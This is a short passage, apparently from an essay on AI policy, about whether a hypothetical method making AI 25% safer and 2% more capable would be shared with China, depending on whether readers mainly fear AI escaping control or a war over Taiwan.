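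Sheehan's hypothetical method, which would make AI 25% safer and 2% more capable, divides people in the same way. People who mainly fear that AI will escape human control would probably share it with China, while those who mainly fear a war over Taiwan might keep it secret even if they accepted both numbers.
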